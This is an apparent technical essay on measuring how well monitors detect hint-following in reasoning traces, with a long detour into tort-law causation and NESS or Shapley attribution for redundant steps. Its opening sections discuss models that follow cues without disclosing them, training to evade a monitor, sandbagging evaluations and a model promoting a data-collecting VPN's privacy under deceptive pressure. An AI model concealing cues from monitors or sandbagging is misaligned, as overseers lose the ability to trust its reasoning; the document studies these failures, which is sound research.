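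The two scores can also move in opposite directions. On logic questions with a suggested answer, self-distillation raised the upper score of Qwen3.5-4B by 12.45 points and lowered the lower score by 6.22, as measured with GPT-OSS-120B. This can happen when the model reaches the target more often without the cue. Suppose p1 stays at 0.8 and the monitor still flags 60% of target answers, but p0 rises from 0.2 to 0.4. R falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and the range for causal recall widens from 0.47–0.8 to 0.2–1. Someone who looked only at the upper limit would report better monitorability, even though the monitor flags the same share of target answers.

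A monitor can also score high on both limits while attributing answers to a cue that didn't cause them. Suppose the monitor flags all 80 of the (B) answers in the earlier example and none of the other 20 runs. Causal recall and specificity are then both 1. But the model would have answered (B) without the note in 20 to 40 of those 80 runs, so up to half of the flags point to a cue that made no difference. The specificity term doesn't count these false attributions because it covers only runs that didn't reach the target. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this term isn't causal.

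The reinforcement learning method may encourage such false attributions because it rewards the model for naming the cue whenever the answer meets the target, whether or not the cue caused the answer. In one test, the model chooses the main selling point for a VPN app that claims to protect privacy but collects user data. The prompt warns that the app may get fewer downloads if the model doesn't highlight privacy. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B wrote that it rejected the pressure to deceive, but it still promoted the app's privacy. The monitors flagged that trace in 1 of 12 judgements. After each kind of training, the model linked its choice to the pressure for downloads in its trace, and the monitors flagged the trace in all 12 judgements.

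The trained traces are easier to monitor, and the original trace contradicted its own answer. But privacy is an obvious selling point for a VPN, so the model might have chosen it without the pressure. The other two methods are less prone to this problem because their guidance also covers cases where the model rejects the cue and, for self-distillation, cases where the model agrees with the cue independently.

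Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, instead reward traces for carrying information about the model's own output. The method needs neither a monitor nor labelled examples. It improved monitorability in three models whose traces had become less revealing, one of them through training that taught it to evade a monitor. Fu and colleagues object that such rewards can encourage information unrelated to what the monitor is meant to detect. For example, a trace with "(B)" in its first line is very informative about the output but doesn't mention the professor.

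It is also unclear how reliably a model trained to disclose cues would do so if it had a reason to hide them. Fu and colleagues did not test their trained models with instructions to conceal the cue or evade the monitor. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their traces contain.

### Effects that are only noise

These formulas treat p1 and p0 as known, but an experimenter has to estimate them. If a cue has no effect, the estimated p1 will still exceed the estimated p0 about half the time. OpenAI originally kept every problem with a positive estimated effect, so its scores included many problems where the cue had no effect for the monitor to detect.

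Guan and colleagues describe a false alarm this produced in an evaluation whose prompt encourages the model to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. During a frontier model's reinforcement learning, the monitorability score appeared to drop, as if the model were learning to hide its sandbagging. But the prompt's average effect had fallen towards zero over the same period. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that many of the wrong answers late in training weren't the one the prompt hinted at. The model was mostly making ordinary mistakes, and the score penalized the monitor for not attributing them to sandbagging.

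Keeping only problems whose estimated effect is more than 1.96 times its standard error removes most of the noise, but it favours problems where chance has exaggerated the effect. R is then too high, which makes the range for causal recall too narrow. For example, if the true rates are 0.8 and 0.4 but the rates in the selected data are 0.9 and 0.3, a detection rate of 0.6 gives a range of 0.4 to 0.9 instead of the correct 0.2 to 1.

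Guan and colleagues avoid most of this with the 60–40 split described earlier, which they call cross-fitting. They apply the 1.96 rule to 18 runs in each arm and calculate the score from the other 12. In the sandbagging evaluation, fewer than 10% of problems passed the rule from about step 600 of training onwards. OpenAI doesn't report a score below that threshold, so the results have a gap in place of the apparent decline.

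The filter doesn't remove the bias completely, because it also requires a positive effect in the 12 runs used for the score. Suppose a cue has no effect and the model gives the target answer half the time in both arms. About 3% of such cases would pass the first stage by chance. Those that also pass the second stage would show an average effect of about 0.19 instead of the true value of 0.

Fu and colleagues estimate the rates from eight runs in each arm and include a problem if p1 exceeds p0 both before and after training. With eight runs, a cue with no effect would still show p1 above p0 in a single model about 40% of the time, again assuming that the target answer occurs half the time. In those cases, its apparent effect would average 0.24. Some of the 14 improvements that clear the original range may therefore be less secure than they look, especially the four smallest.

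Discarding unusable outputs can cause a different error, which more runs won't fix. If a cue makes the model refuse in a third of runs and the experimenter drops the refusals, the two arms no longer contain comparable runs. The difference between p1 and p0 then reflects both the cue's effect on the answer and its effect on which runs remain. Counting a refusal as a failure to reach the target avoids this error.

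### Confidence intervals for a range

As with PNS, more runs help estimate the limits on causal recall more precisely but don't bring them closer together. In the example with a range of 0.2 to 1, the standard error of the lower limit would be about 0.28 with 30 runs in each arm and about 0.03 with 3,000.

A report can show both the range and the sampling error by adding a margin of error at each end. How large the margin should be depends on whether the confidence interval is meant to contain the true value or the whole range of values compatible with the data. Fu and colleagues note that the economists Guido Imbens and Charles Manski drew this distinction in 2004.

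Suppose the estimated range is 0.47 to 0.8 and each limit has a standard error of 0.05. An interval that contains the whole range with at least 95% confidence needs a margin of 1.96 standard errors at each end, which gives 0.37 to 0.90. An interval that only has to contain the true value needs a margin of 1.64 standard errors, which gives 0.39 to 0.88. The smaller margin is enough because the true value can't be close to both ends of a wide range, so only an error at one end is likely to exclude it. When p0 is 0, the range shrinks to a point and an error in either direction can exclude the true value, so the margin must be 1.96 standard errors again.

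## How does tort law treat a cause that was not needed?

Causal recall leaves out hints that a model followed if it would have reached the same answer without them. PN has the same gap, because it measures only how likely it is that the outcome would not have occurred without its supposed cause. Courts normally apply the same test in tort law, which determines when one person must compensate another for harm, but for more than a century they have met cases in which the test gives an absurd result.

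### Two fires and one house

Conduct passes the but-for test if the harm would not have happened without it. Fischer (1992), in *Causation in Fact in Omission Cases*, calls this the most widely accepted test of factual causation. If a spark from a train sets a dry leaf alight, the spark passes the test, but so do the oxygen in the air and the dryness of the leaf.

Every harm has many factual causes, so courts also ask whether a defendant who factually caused a harm should be responsible for it. Lawyers traditionally call this question proximate cause. *Causation and the Law* (Fumerton and Kress, 2001) gives an example in which someone recklessly throws a stone that stuns a bird. The bird falls into a smokestack, catches fire, flies off and sets light to a fireworks factory, and the explosion shakes a flowerpot onto a person ten blocks away. The person would not have been hurt without the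 throw, but the thrower could escape liability because nobody could have foreseen the injury.

The but-for test fails in cases of overdetermination, where more than one set of actual conditions was enough for the result. Suppose two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it. Neither fire was needed, so under the but-for test neither caused the loss.

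American courts did not accept that conclusion. In 1902 a Massachusetts court upheld a verdict against two motorcyclists who had startled a horse by roaring past on either side of its wagon, and in the 1920s courts held railways responsible for merged fires. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of US law called Restatements, allowed for such cases in its first two Restatements of Torts. These required the defendant's conduct to be a "substantial factor" in the harm. Conduct normally had to pass the but-for test to qualify, except when two active forces were each sufficient to cause the harm.

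Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, argues that this exception is too narrow. In one of his examples, a chain can hold 200 pounds until Bob lets a link rust, which reduces the limit to 150. Carol then hangs 220 pounds on the chain and it breaks. It would have broken under Carol's load without the rust, and it would have broken because of the rust if she had kept to the original 200-pound limit. Neither fault was needed for the break, but the exception doesn't apply because rust is not an active force.

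In an even harder case from 1904, twenty-six mills each discharged a little sewage into a creek, and the combined stench made a landowner's property useless. No mill's share was enough to cause the injury, and probably none was necessary. The court held them all liable: "No one defendant caused that injury. All of the defendants did cause it."

### Necessary for a set that was enough

In 1959, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the lawyer Tony Honoré proposed an account of causation in which something can be a cause even if the result would have happened without it. Following David Hume and John Stuart Mill, they treated a cause as one member of a set of conditions that together guarantee the result. Each member must be necessary for its set to guarantee the result, but there can be more than one such set.

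The philosopher J. L. Mackie developed a similar idea, the INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. For example, a short circuit that burns down a house is insufficient because it also needs something flammable nearby, but it is a necessary part of the set because the other conditions would not have produced the fire without it. The whole set is unnecessary because houses can burn down in other ways. According to Fumerton and Kress, Mackie's account excluded causes in cases of overdetermination, where lawyers most needed help.

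Richard Wright's version, the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), can count a condition as a cause even if the outcome would have happened without it. *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation* (Weigand, 2019) quotes his 1985 definition. Under that definition, a condition caused a result exactly when some group of earlier conditions, all of which really existed, was enough to bring the result about and needed that condition as a member.

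In 2001 Wright changed the wording to exclude irrelevant facts, so that the condition must be "necessary for the sufficiency" of the set. If someone with a pink ribbon in her hair starts a fire, a set of conditions sufficient for the fire stays sufficient when the ribbon is added to it. The ribbon fails this test because the set would be sufficient without it.

Fumerton and Kress show that an irrelevant fact can still meet the definition of a cause. Let N be a set of conditions sufficient for a fire, and suppose the owner of the house is wearing a blue shirt. Treat "either the shirt is not blue or N holds" as a single condition. This condition doesn't guarantee a fire alone, but it does once we add that the shirt is blue, so the shirt's being blue appears to be a necessary element of a sufficient set. They repair the definition by excluding any set in which one member contains a complete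 sufficient condition, such as N.

### Fires, doses and timing

The but-for test gives the same answer in all four of these cases, while the NESS test separates the last from the others:

| Condition | Needed for the harm? | NESS cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two fires that merge | No | Yes |
| Any of three doses of poison, when two are fatal | No | Yes |
| A fire that burns the house shortly before another arrives | No | Yes |
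| The fire that arrives after the house has burned | No | No |

In the case of the merged fires, one set of conditions includes the first fire, oxygen, fuel along its path, the absence of heavy rain and a house still standing, but not the second fire. That set was enough to destroy the house, but would not have been enough without the first fire. The same reasoning applies to the second fire.

In the poison case, no single dose is necessary or sufficient for the death. But the first and second doses form a fatal set, and removing either would leave too little to kill. Each dose belongs to such a set, so all three are causes. Wright explains the twenty-six mills the same way, putting each mill in a set with just enough of the others to cause the stench.

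Unequal contributions require an extra step. Suppose two doses of poison are fatal, and one person adds two doses to a cup while another adds one. The double dose is necessary and sufficient for the death, and the single dose appears to be neither. Wright would describe the first person's contribution as "at least one dose", which is true, and the single dose then completes a fatal set. He denies that this is a verbal trick. This description fits the view that all the poison in the cup helped to kill the victim, but it also means that a very small contribution to a very large harm can count as a cause.

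The two fires that arrive at different times are a case of preemption, in which one sufficient cause acts before another can. The late fire would have destroyed the house if the early one had not. But the late fire's set of conditions must include a house still standing when it arrives, and the early fire had already destroyed the house.

### Why the causal process has to finish

In another of Wright's examples, Bob puts a deadly poison with no antidote in Mary's tea. She is certain to drink it within minutes, but Dave shoots and kills her first. Once the poison is in the tea, the facts guarantee that Mary will soon die. If a logical guarantee were enough for causation, Bob's poison would be a cause of her death, even though she never drank it.

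Wright therefore requires a completed causal process. For poison to be the cause, every condition in the general account of how poison kills must have occurred, including that the victim drank it and that it stayed in her body long enough while she was alive. Mary never drank the tea, but every condition for death by shooting occurred, so the shot was the cause.

Without this requirement, a test can mistake a preempted factor for a cause, as a rival test by the legal scholar Jane Stapleton shows. Her test removes other factors one at a time until the harm depends on the one being tested. If we remove the shot, Mary still dies from the poison, and if we then remove the poison, she lives. The test therefore counts the poison as a cause of her death, even though the shot killed her. Stapleton adds a rule against removing a factor that preempted the one being tested, but Wright objects that anyone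 applying the rule must already know which cause was preempted.

Another possible repair is to describe the harm more precisely. Mary would not have died at that exact moment without the shot, so the but-for test would identify Dave as a cause but not Bob. This fails if the poison would have killed her at the same instant. It can also make irrelevant details count as causes, because if the harm is described as "death while wearing pink suspenders", the suspenders become necessary.

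### The charge of circularity

Fumerton and Kress accuse Wright of much the same circularity that he finds in Stapleton's rule. In their example, a collapsed bridge blocks a river and delays a ship. A second bridge further upstream has also collapsed and would have stopped the ship anyway. Wright says the second collapse was not a cause of the delay because the ship never reached it.

But no ship below a blocked channel can get past it, wherever the ship is. This general fact and the second collapse together guarantee that the ship won't reach its port, so the second collapse is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Wright can exclude the second collapse by requiring causal sufficiency instead of sufficiency under the laws of nature, but then he is using the idea of causation to define causation.

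A reliable connection isn't always a causal one. A falling barometer, for example, can reliably precede a storm without causing it. Wright replied in 2001 that he had always meant sufficiency to be causal, running from cause to effect with every stage actually completed. He thanked Fumerton and Kress for showing that he needed to say so explicitly.

This gives the right answers about the tea and the bridges, but it doesn't remove the circularity. The problem is more serious for a philosopher who wants to define causation than for a court, which can rely on what people already know about how fires spread and poisons work. Fumerton and Kress accept that the test could still be useful with that knowledge. But someone who knows only which combinations of conditions lead to the harm can't use the test to identify a preempted cause.

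They also object that the NESS test assumes a deterministic world. Suppose someone plants a bomb in your house that goes off when a particular radioactive atom decays, which might take five minutes or two thousand years. The bomb explodes after five minutes. No set of earlier conditions guaranteed the explosion, so planting the bomb fails the NESS test, although it passes the but-for test. If a neighbour had also planted an ordinary bomb timed to explode ten minutes later, planting the first bomb would fail both tests, even though that bomb plainly destroyed the house.

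### Two people who both failed to act

Cases in which two people each fail to act are among the most difficult. In a 1928 Alabama case, a car rental company did not repair a car's brakes, and the driver hit a pedestrian without trying to brake. Repairing the brakes would not have prevented the accident, because the driver would not have used them, and pressing the pedal would not have prevented it either, because the brakes would have failed. Neither omission passes the but-for test, yet the pedestrian would have been safe if both the company and the driver had done what they should.

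The court held that the company's failure was not a cause. Wright first explained the ruling by saying that the driver's failure was sufficient whether or not the brakes worked, and that faulty brakes matter only if someone tries to use them. Fischer pointed out that the argument works in reverse, since faulty brakes are sufficient whether or not anyone presses the pedal. He concluded that courts can resolve such cases satisfactorily only by appealing to policy. These cases are common, for example when a manufacturer leaves a necessary instruction off a label that the user never reads.

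Wright's later answer depends on the order of the steps in a safeguard. The brakes work only after the driver presses the pedal. Since the driver never pressed it, the process failed at that step and the state of the brakes had no effect. He contrasts this with a fire that can be prevented only if two people each turn off a switch. Neither switch depends on the other, so if both people fail to act, both omissions are causes. In *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability*, Wright (2022) says the analysis should focus on the point at which the preventive process irretrievably failed.

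This explanation is better than the first and fits most of the decided cases. It also requires knowledge of the mechanism. In both examples, harm occurs unless both people act, so no amount of data on outcomes would show that the brakes should be treated differently from the switches.

### What American law adopted

The American Law Institute dropped "substantial factor" from its Third Restatement of Torts, whose volume on physical and emotional harm appeared in 2010. Section 26 makes the but-for test the general rule. Under Section 27, which deals with multiple sufficient causes, each of several acts counts as a factual cause if it would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time in the absence of the others. This covers the merged fires but not a fire that arrives after the house has burned down, because that fire would not have caused the harm at the same time.

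Section 27 as worded doesn't cover the three doses, since one dose alone would not have killed anyone. An official comment extends the section to conduct that is sufficient only in combination with other conduct. In the comment's example, seven companies each release one unit of pollution, and five units are enough to cause an injury. All seven are factual causes, as they would be under the NESS test.

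Weigand, a defence lawyer, objects that this comment expands the section and may contradict it. A defendant could be liable for conduct that was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm, which he thinks weakens the link between wrongdoing and responsibility unacceptably. Fumerton and Kress describe a case with even more causes. If a railway worker fails to pull a switch and two trains collide, the collision also required that nobody was supervising the worker closely, so Bill Gates's failure to supervise the worker is a NESS cause.

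Wright answers that the NESS test covers only the factual question. Courts consider only wrongful conduct, and they can then limit liability, for example when the injury was not among the foreseeable risks that made the conduct wrongful. This resolves the Bill Gates example, but Weigand's polluters acted wrongfully and the injury may have been foreseeable. Section 36 of the Restatement removes their liability if their contribution to an overdetermined harm was trivial. Someone whose negligent contribution was small but necessary for the harm is still liable.

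Massachusetts adopted part of this scheme in 2021, in Doull v. Foster. Laura Doull had visited a medical practice three times with shortness of breath. The nurse practitioner, Anna Foster, did not diagnose the blockage in Doull's lung arteries, and Doull later died of complications. The jury found Foster negligent but decided that her mistake had not caused the harm. A defence expert had testified that Doull had already had the disease for so long that an earlier diagnosis would not have changed the outcome.

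Doull's family argued that the judge should have asked the jury whether the negligence was a substantial contributing factor, because there were several possible causes. Kafker (2021) rejected this argument, writing for the majority of the state's highest court in *Seth Doull & another vs. Anna C. Foster & another*. He reasoned that a harm can have many but-for causes, so the presence of several causes is not enough reason to abandon the but-for test. He also found that the word "substantial" was confusing and might lead jurors to excuse a defendant whose conduct was necessary for the harm, or to blame one whose serious negligence had made no difference.

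For multiple sufficient causes, the court adopted a jury instruction based on section 27, using an example of two campfires that merge and burn down a hunting lodge. Each cause must be sufficient on its own and operating when the harm occurs. The court did not adopt the full NESS test, and Kafker mentions sets of causes only as an optional aid to thinking about the but-for test. Read literally, the new instruction doesn't cover a case with three doses where any two together are fatal but one alone is not. The court kept the substantial-factor test for asbestos and other toxic exposures, where it is often impossible to prove which exposures were necessary.

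Two of the five judges agreed with the result but wanted to keep the old test for cases with multiple causes. Justice Lowy warned that the change would hurt plaintiffs with legitimate claims. The majority called cases of multiple sufficient causes exceedingly rare, but Fischer's examples of unread labels suggest that they are more common if omissions count as causes.

### More probable than not

Courts also have to decide how sure they must be that negligence caused the harm. Fischer gives the example of a drunk person who falls down a badly lit staircase. Better lighting might have prevented the fall, but nobody can repeat the fall with better lighting to find out. In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant's negligence was "more probable than not" a cause of the harm. Weigand explains that this doesn't require ruling out every other possibility.

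Under the but-for test, this standard requires a PN above one half. Each of the two merged fires has a PN of zero, so neither meets it.

Under exogeneity, PN is at least the excess risk ratio, (S1 − S0) / S1, where S1 is now the risk of an illness with an exposure and S0 is the risk without it. If the exposure doubles the risk, PN is at least one half, and if it more than doubles the risk, PN meets the standard. For example, if 30 in 1,000 exposed workers and 10 in 1,000 unexposed workers fall ill, PN is at least two thirds.

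If exposure less than doubles the risk, PN can still exceed one half. Suppose only 15 in 1,000 exposed workers fall ill, against the same 10 in 1,000 without exposure. PN is then at least one third, but it could be as high as 1. If the exposure protected nobody, it caused 5 of the 15 illnesses. If it also prevented 3 illnesses, it must have caused 8 of the 15, and PN is 0.53. A court can reasonably say that these figures alone don't prove the plaintiff's case, but it would be wrong to say they prove the exposure probably made no difference. In Tian and Pearl's invented drug lawsuit, the increase in risk is small and PN is 1.

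Greenland and Robins, who first published this lower bound, also criticize the doubling rule because the excess number of illnesses can differ from the number to which the exposure contributed. An exposure can bring about an illness that something else would have caused later. Suppose the exposure started the illness in all 15 workers, but 10 of them would have developed it from another source before the study ended. The study would show 15 cases against 10, so PN would be one third even though the exposure had contributed to every case. Comparing only the number of illnesses can't distinguish this exposure from one that contributed to just 5 cases.

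This is preemption across a population, and the problem remains even if the exposure never protects anyone. Under the NESS test, the exposure caused all 15 illnesses because the other processes had not finished. In a deterministic world, every but-for cause is also a NESS cause, so a more than doubled risk is enough to show that the exposure probably contributed. A smaller increase doesn't settle causation under either test.

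A finding that the exposure contributed may not entitle the worker to full compensation. Wright describes a "no worse off" limit on damages for losses that would have happened even if no one had done anything wrong. If the 10 workers would soon have developed the same illness from an innocent source, a court could find that the exposure caused their illness and still award them less. Wright says people often confuse this limit with the but-for test, and so treat a reason for reducing damages as proof that the defendant caused nothing.

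## What does the NESS test add when reasoning steps back each other up?

Reasoning models often write the same result twice, or check a finished calculation by another method. Either step is then enough and neither is necessary, as with the two merged fires. Each step has a PN of zero, but the NESS test can credit both. It can also credit some steps that score zero on both halves of the True-Thinking Score (TTS).

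### How redundant traces are

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 1,880 traces in which four reasoning models had solved mathematics problems correctly. They cut each trace after its first step, then after its second and so on, and made the model answer immediately. On average, the models could reach the right answer without the last 61% to 93% of the steps, depending on the model and the problem set. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step alone was enough to reach the right answer in at least half the traces.

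Some of this redundancy may not come from steps backing each other up. Zhai and colleagues never tested a trace with no steps, so a model that needed only the opening step may have been able to answer from the question alone. Qwen3-30B-Thinking could do without 91% of its steps, but GPT-4o mini, given the same shortened traces, could do without only 31% to 34%. Zhai and colleagues attribute this gap to Qwen3's familiarity with its own style. Qwen3 may also be better at solving the problems without the missing steps.

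Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, removed steps from anywhere in the trace. Their procedure repeatedly deletes the step whose loss does the least harm, provided the answer stays the same, and stops when deleting any remaining step would change the answer. It removed 46% of steps on average, and the models still gave their original answer in 86% of cases. Since the procedure forbids deletions that change the answer, the check during pruning evidently didn't always match the final test. Chowdhury and Manocha call the smallest set of steps that preserves the answer a minimal core, and point out that a trace can have more than one.

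### Any two of three

A long prompt lists the vehicles in a car park, all of them cars or motorbikes, and asks how many wheels they have in total. Suppose the model can't count a long list without writing the counts down. It writes:

1. There are 20 vehicles.
2. 12 of them are cars.
3. 8 of them are motorbikes.

It then answers 64. Any two of these lines determine the third, so any two are enough for the answer, but one alone is not. Suppose also that the model always gives the same answer to the same text. An experimenter who deletes lines would then find:

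| Other lines kept | Answer with line 3 | Answer without line 3 | Effect of line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| 1 only | 64 | another answer | 1 |
| 2 only | 64 | another answer | 1 |
| Neither | another answer | another answer | 0 |

Deleting line 3 changes nothing when lines 1 and 2 are intact, so its average effect, PN and PNS are all 0. Line 3 also doesn't help when lines 1 and 2 are both missing. TTS covers only these two contexts, the top and bottom rows, so line 3 has a TTS of 0. But line 3 is necessary whenever exactly one of the other two lines is present.

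To apply the NESS test to a trace, let s be the step being tested and W any subset of the other written steps. The experimenter keeps the steps in W as the model wrote them and replaces all the rest. Step s passes if, for at least one choice of W:

- the model gives the reference answer when s is kept, and
- it gives another answer when s is replaced.

Line 3 passes with W = {line 1} and also with W = {line 2}. The other two lines pass in the same way.

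The difference matters even for pruning, where TTS otherwise works well. TTS uses the answer the model gives right after each step, so line 1 scores 0, line 2 scores 0.5 and line 3 scores 0. Deleting the two lines that score 0 would leave the model with only the number of cars, and it could no longer answer.

### What counts as enough

The roles of the three lines depend on how the experimenter edits them. If line 3 is changed to "9 of them are motorbikes" instead of deleted, the lines contradict each other, with no indication of which one is wrong, and the model may stop answering 64. Under this kind of edit, the answer depends on every line, and the lines no longer back each other up.

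*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2021) gives a formal version of the test that addresses this. It describes a system by equations that give each variable as a function of the variables that directly influence it. A set of values is sufficient for an outcome only if the outcome follows whatever values all the other variables take. By this standard, lines 1 and 2 are sufficient if line 3 can only be left as it is or blanked out, but not if it might contain a wrong number that confuses the model.

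Nobody can try every replacement for a sentence, so a test on a trace can only approximate this standard. Experimenters therefore need to state which replacements they used when they report a NESS result, just as they do when they report an average effect.

### From a pass to a score

When the model samples its answers, each context W has its own pair of rates, S1(W) with the original step and S0(W) with its replacement. The difference between them, if positive, is the lower bound on PNS in that context. The most direct way to turn the NESS test into a number is to take the largest of these lower bounds:

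largest effect = max over W of [S1(W) − S0(W)]

Line 3 scores 1. This number shows how much the step matters in the context where it matters most.

Another option is to average over the contexts. Leo Gao proposed a well-known average of this kind for traces, the Shapley value, in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* (2023). It comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the members. For a trace, imagine starting with every step replaced and restoring the original steps one at a time, in random order. The Shapley value of a step is the average change in the rate of the reference answer at the moment its turn comes. With n steps in total and |W| steps in the context:

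Shapley value of s = Σ over W of [ |W|! (n − 1 − |W|)! / n! ] × [S1(W) − S0(W)]

The fraction is the share of random orders in which exactly the steps in W come before s. In the car park example, the answer appears when the second line is restored. Each line comes second in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The steps' Shapley values always add up to the effect of the whole trace, which is 1 here.

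Gao turned to this method after finding that single edits often had little effect. Gao changed a number in a GPT-4 trace by up to 3 and let the model rewrite everything after it. When the original answer had been right, GPT-4 still reached it in 68% of cases, compared with 33% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's rate was 65% even on problems it couldn't solve without a trace, so an ability to answer directly can't explain most of these recoveries. Gao suggests that a model may use the most common value from several places in the text, so changing any one of them has little effect. If a model uses the majority value among three, each of the three gets a Shapley value of 1/3.

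Gao blanked out combinations of numbers in a trace to measure how much each one influenced later numbers. In one short example trace, influence was more spread out in more capable models, equivalent to an even split among about 2.2 earlier numbers for an early GPT-3 model, 2.6 for GPT-3.5 and 3.1 for GPT-4. However, Gao rescaled the scores for each number to add up to 1, so a number that hardly depended on the trace received as much total attribution as one that depended on it completely.

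Shapley values average over random orders of adding steps, but the experimenter can still keep each step in its original position in the text. This answers a reader of the post who objected that language models are sensitive to order. A better version of the objection is that many of the combinations of steps are strange. For example, the model would not write a trace that has line 7 but none of the six lines it refers to, so the model's response to that trace may be weak evidence of how it normally reasons.

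### When the two agree

If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, and restoring an original step never changes the reference answer to a different one (monotonicity in every context), then a step s passes the NESS test exactly when its Shapley value is positive. Under these conditions, S1(W) − S0(W) is either 0 or 1 for every W. It is 1 when the model gives the reference answer with W and s but not with W alone, which is the NESS condition. The Shapley value is a weighted sum of these differences, and all the weights are positive, so it is positive exactly when at least one difference is 1.

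Without monotonicity, the Shapley value can be 0 for a step the answer depends on. Suppose a trace converts prices from pounds to pence, then divides the total by 100 to get back to pounds. Deleting only the first conversion makes the answer 100 times too small, and deleting only the second makes it 100 times too large, so each has a PN of 1 in the full trace. Deleting both leaves a correct calculation in pounds. Restoring the first conversion therefore corrects the answer if the second is present but makes it wrong if the second is missing, so the first conversion's Shapley value is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0.

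The Shapley value also shares a weakness with TTS. For the second of two steps, the Shapley formula gives equal weight to the context where the first is intact and the context where it is replaced. That is TTS, apart from the absolute values. Both scores therefore give 0.5 to a step the model needs together with another and 0.5 to a duplicate. Measuring PN with the other steps intact and PS with the other steps replaced separates the two:

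| | Two steps needed together | Two duplicates | Any two of three | Ignored step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PN, others intact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PS, others replaced | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Passes NESS | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

(The last column assumes that the other steps are enough for the answer when they are intact and that the model fails without them.) PN and PS can't distinguish a line in the car park trace from a step the model ignores. The NESS test can, because it also covers contexts where only some of the other steps are present.

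### The number of contexts

Each step in an n-step trace has 2ⁿ⁻¹ contexts, and testing the step requires runs with and without it in every context. A ten-step trace has 512 contexts per step, and a thirty-step trace has about 537 million. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, and a trace of that length would have more than 10⁴² contexts per sentence.

Sampling makes the Shapley value practical to estimate. An experimenter can pick a random order, restore the steps one by one and record the change each time, which gives one observation for every step. If the model is deterministic, 100 orders on a thirty-step trace take about 3,100 runs. If monotonicity also holds, the standard error of each estimate is at most 0.05. Xin, Shen and colleagues (2025) reduce the computation further with stratified sampling, which divides the possible combinations into groups and samples from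 each. They apply it to mathematical expressions in the worked examples that users put in prompts, but the same approach would suit steps in a model's own trace.

Searching for a NESS context can take even less computation. The experimenter goes through the steps other than s in random order and deletes each one whose loss doesn't change the answer, then deletes s. If the answer now changes, s passes, and the steps that remain are the context W in which s is necessary. Each search takes about n runs. A failed search doesn't show that s fails the test, because a different order can leave different steps. If restoring a step never changes the original answer to a different one, at least one order works for any step that passes.

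The procedure from Chowdhury and Manocha is similar but doesn't exempt any particular step from deletion. In the car park trace, all three deletions would be equally harmless, so the procedure would break the tie by position, delete line 1 and keep the other two. Line 1 would look redundant even though it had the same role as the others.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. AttriCoT deletes each sentence of the prompt and the reasoning trace in turn and measures how much less probable every later sentence becomes. It then fits a linear model in which each sentence adds a fixed amount to the log probability of the later ones. On school mathematics problems, AttriCoT predicted the effects of deletions better than the masking method from *Thought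 Anchors*, by up to 15% to 30% depending on the model.

When sentences are deleted one at a time, two exact duplicates each score near zero. An enhanced version of AttriCoT also deletes as many random pairs as there are sentences. But thirty sentences form 435 pairs, so thirty random pairs would include a particular pair of duplicates only about 7% of the time. A linear model also can't represent backups properly, because in such a model a sentence contributes the same amount whatever else is present. Wei and colleagues mention that functions built from "and" and "or" could replace it.

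### Different routes to the same answer

The NESS test for a trace treats the steps as separate inputs, but earlier steps also produce later ones. Beckers allows for this by defining a NESS cause as an event linked to the outcome by a chain in which each event is a direct NESS cause of the next. This definition can count too many steps as causes. Suppose that after working out 64, the model writes "Could any of the motorbikes have a sidecar?", goes through the list and finds none. The doubt caused the check, and once the model had raised the doubt, the check kept the answer at 64. By Beckers's definition, the doubt was a cause of the answer, although the model would have answered 64 straight away if it had never raised the doubt.

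Beckers therefore adds a counterfactual condition and calls the result the CNESS definition. The event must lead to the outcome along some route, and at least one alternative to the event must be such that it would not have led to the same outcome along that route or a shortened version of it. The doubt fails this test because, without it, the model would have reached 64 by a shortened version of the same route that leaves out the check.

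The condition is weaker than the but-for test because the alternative may still produce the outcome in a new way. In one example, a trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee hesitates. Without the trainee's shot, the victim would still have died, but from a shot that the supervisor never actually fired. The trainee's shot is therefore a CNESS cause.

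The CNESS definition helps with models that repair their mistakes. In the problem about shirts and hats, a model given 46 instead of 48 for the shirts often notices the error and still answers £75, which gives the shirt line a low PN. But it reaches £75 through a correction that the original trace didn't contain. If the original run carried 48 straight into the total, the line is a CNESS cause of the answer, even though the model would usually have reached the same answer without it. The definition is hard to apply because it requires the equations, including which earlier text each step actually used, and edits to the text reveal these only indirectly.

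Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a different definition of actual causation. In Halpern's later version, a set of events is a cause if changing all of them would change the outcome while some other variables are held at their actual values, and no smaller subset has the same effect. In the car park trace, changing line 3 alone doesn't change the answer, but deleting lines 1 and 3 together does, so the pair is a cause and line 3 is only part of that cause.

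Hana Chockler and Halpern turned a related idea into a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the variable being scored. When the model needs two steps together, each has a responsibility of 1, because the answer already depends on it. A duplicate step has a responsibility of 1/2, as does each line in the car park trace. Unlike the Shapley value, this score distinguishes jointly needed steps from duplicates.

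### Scoring necessity and sufficiency together

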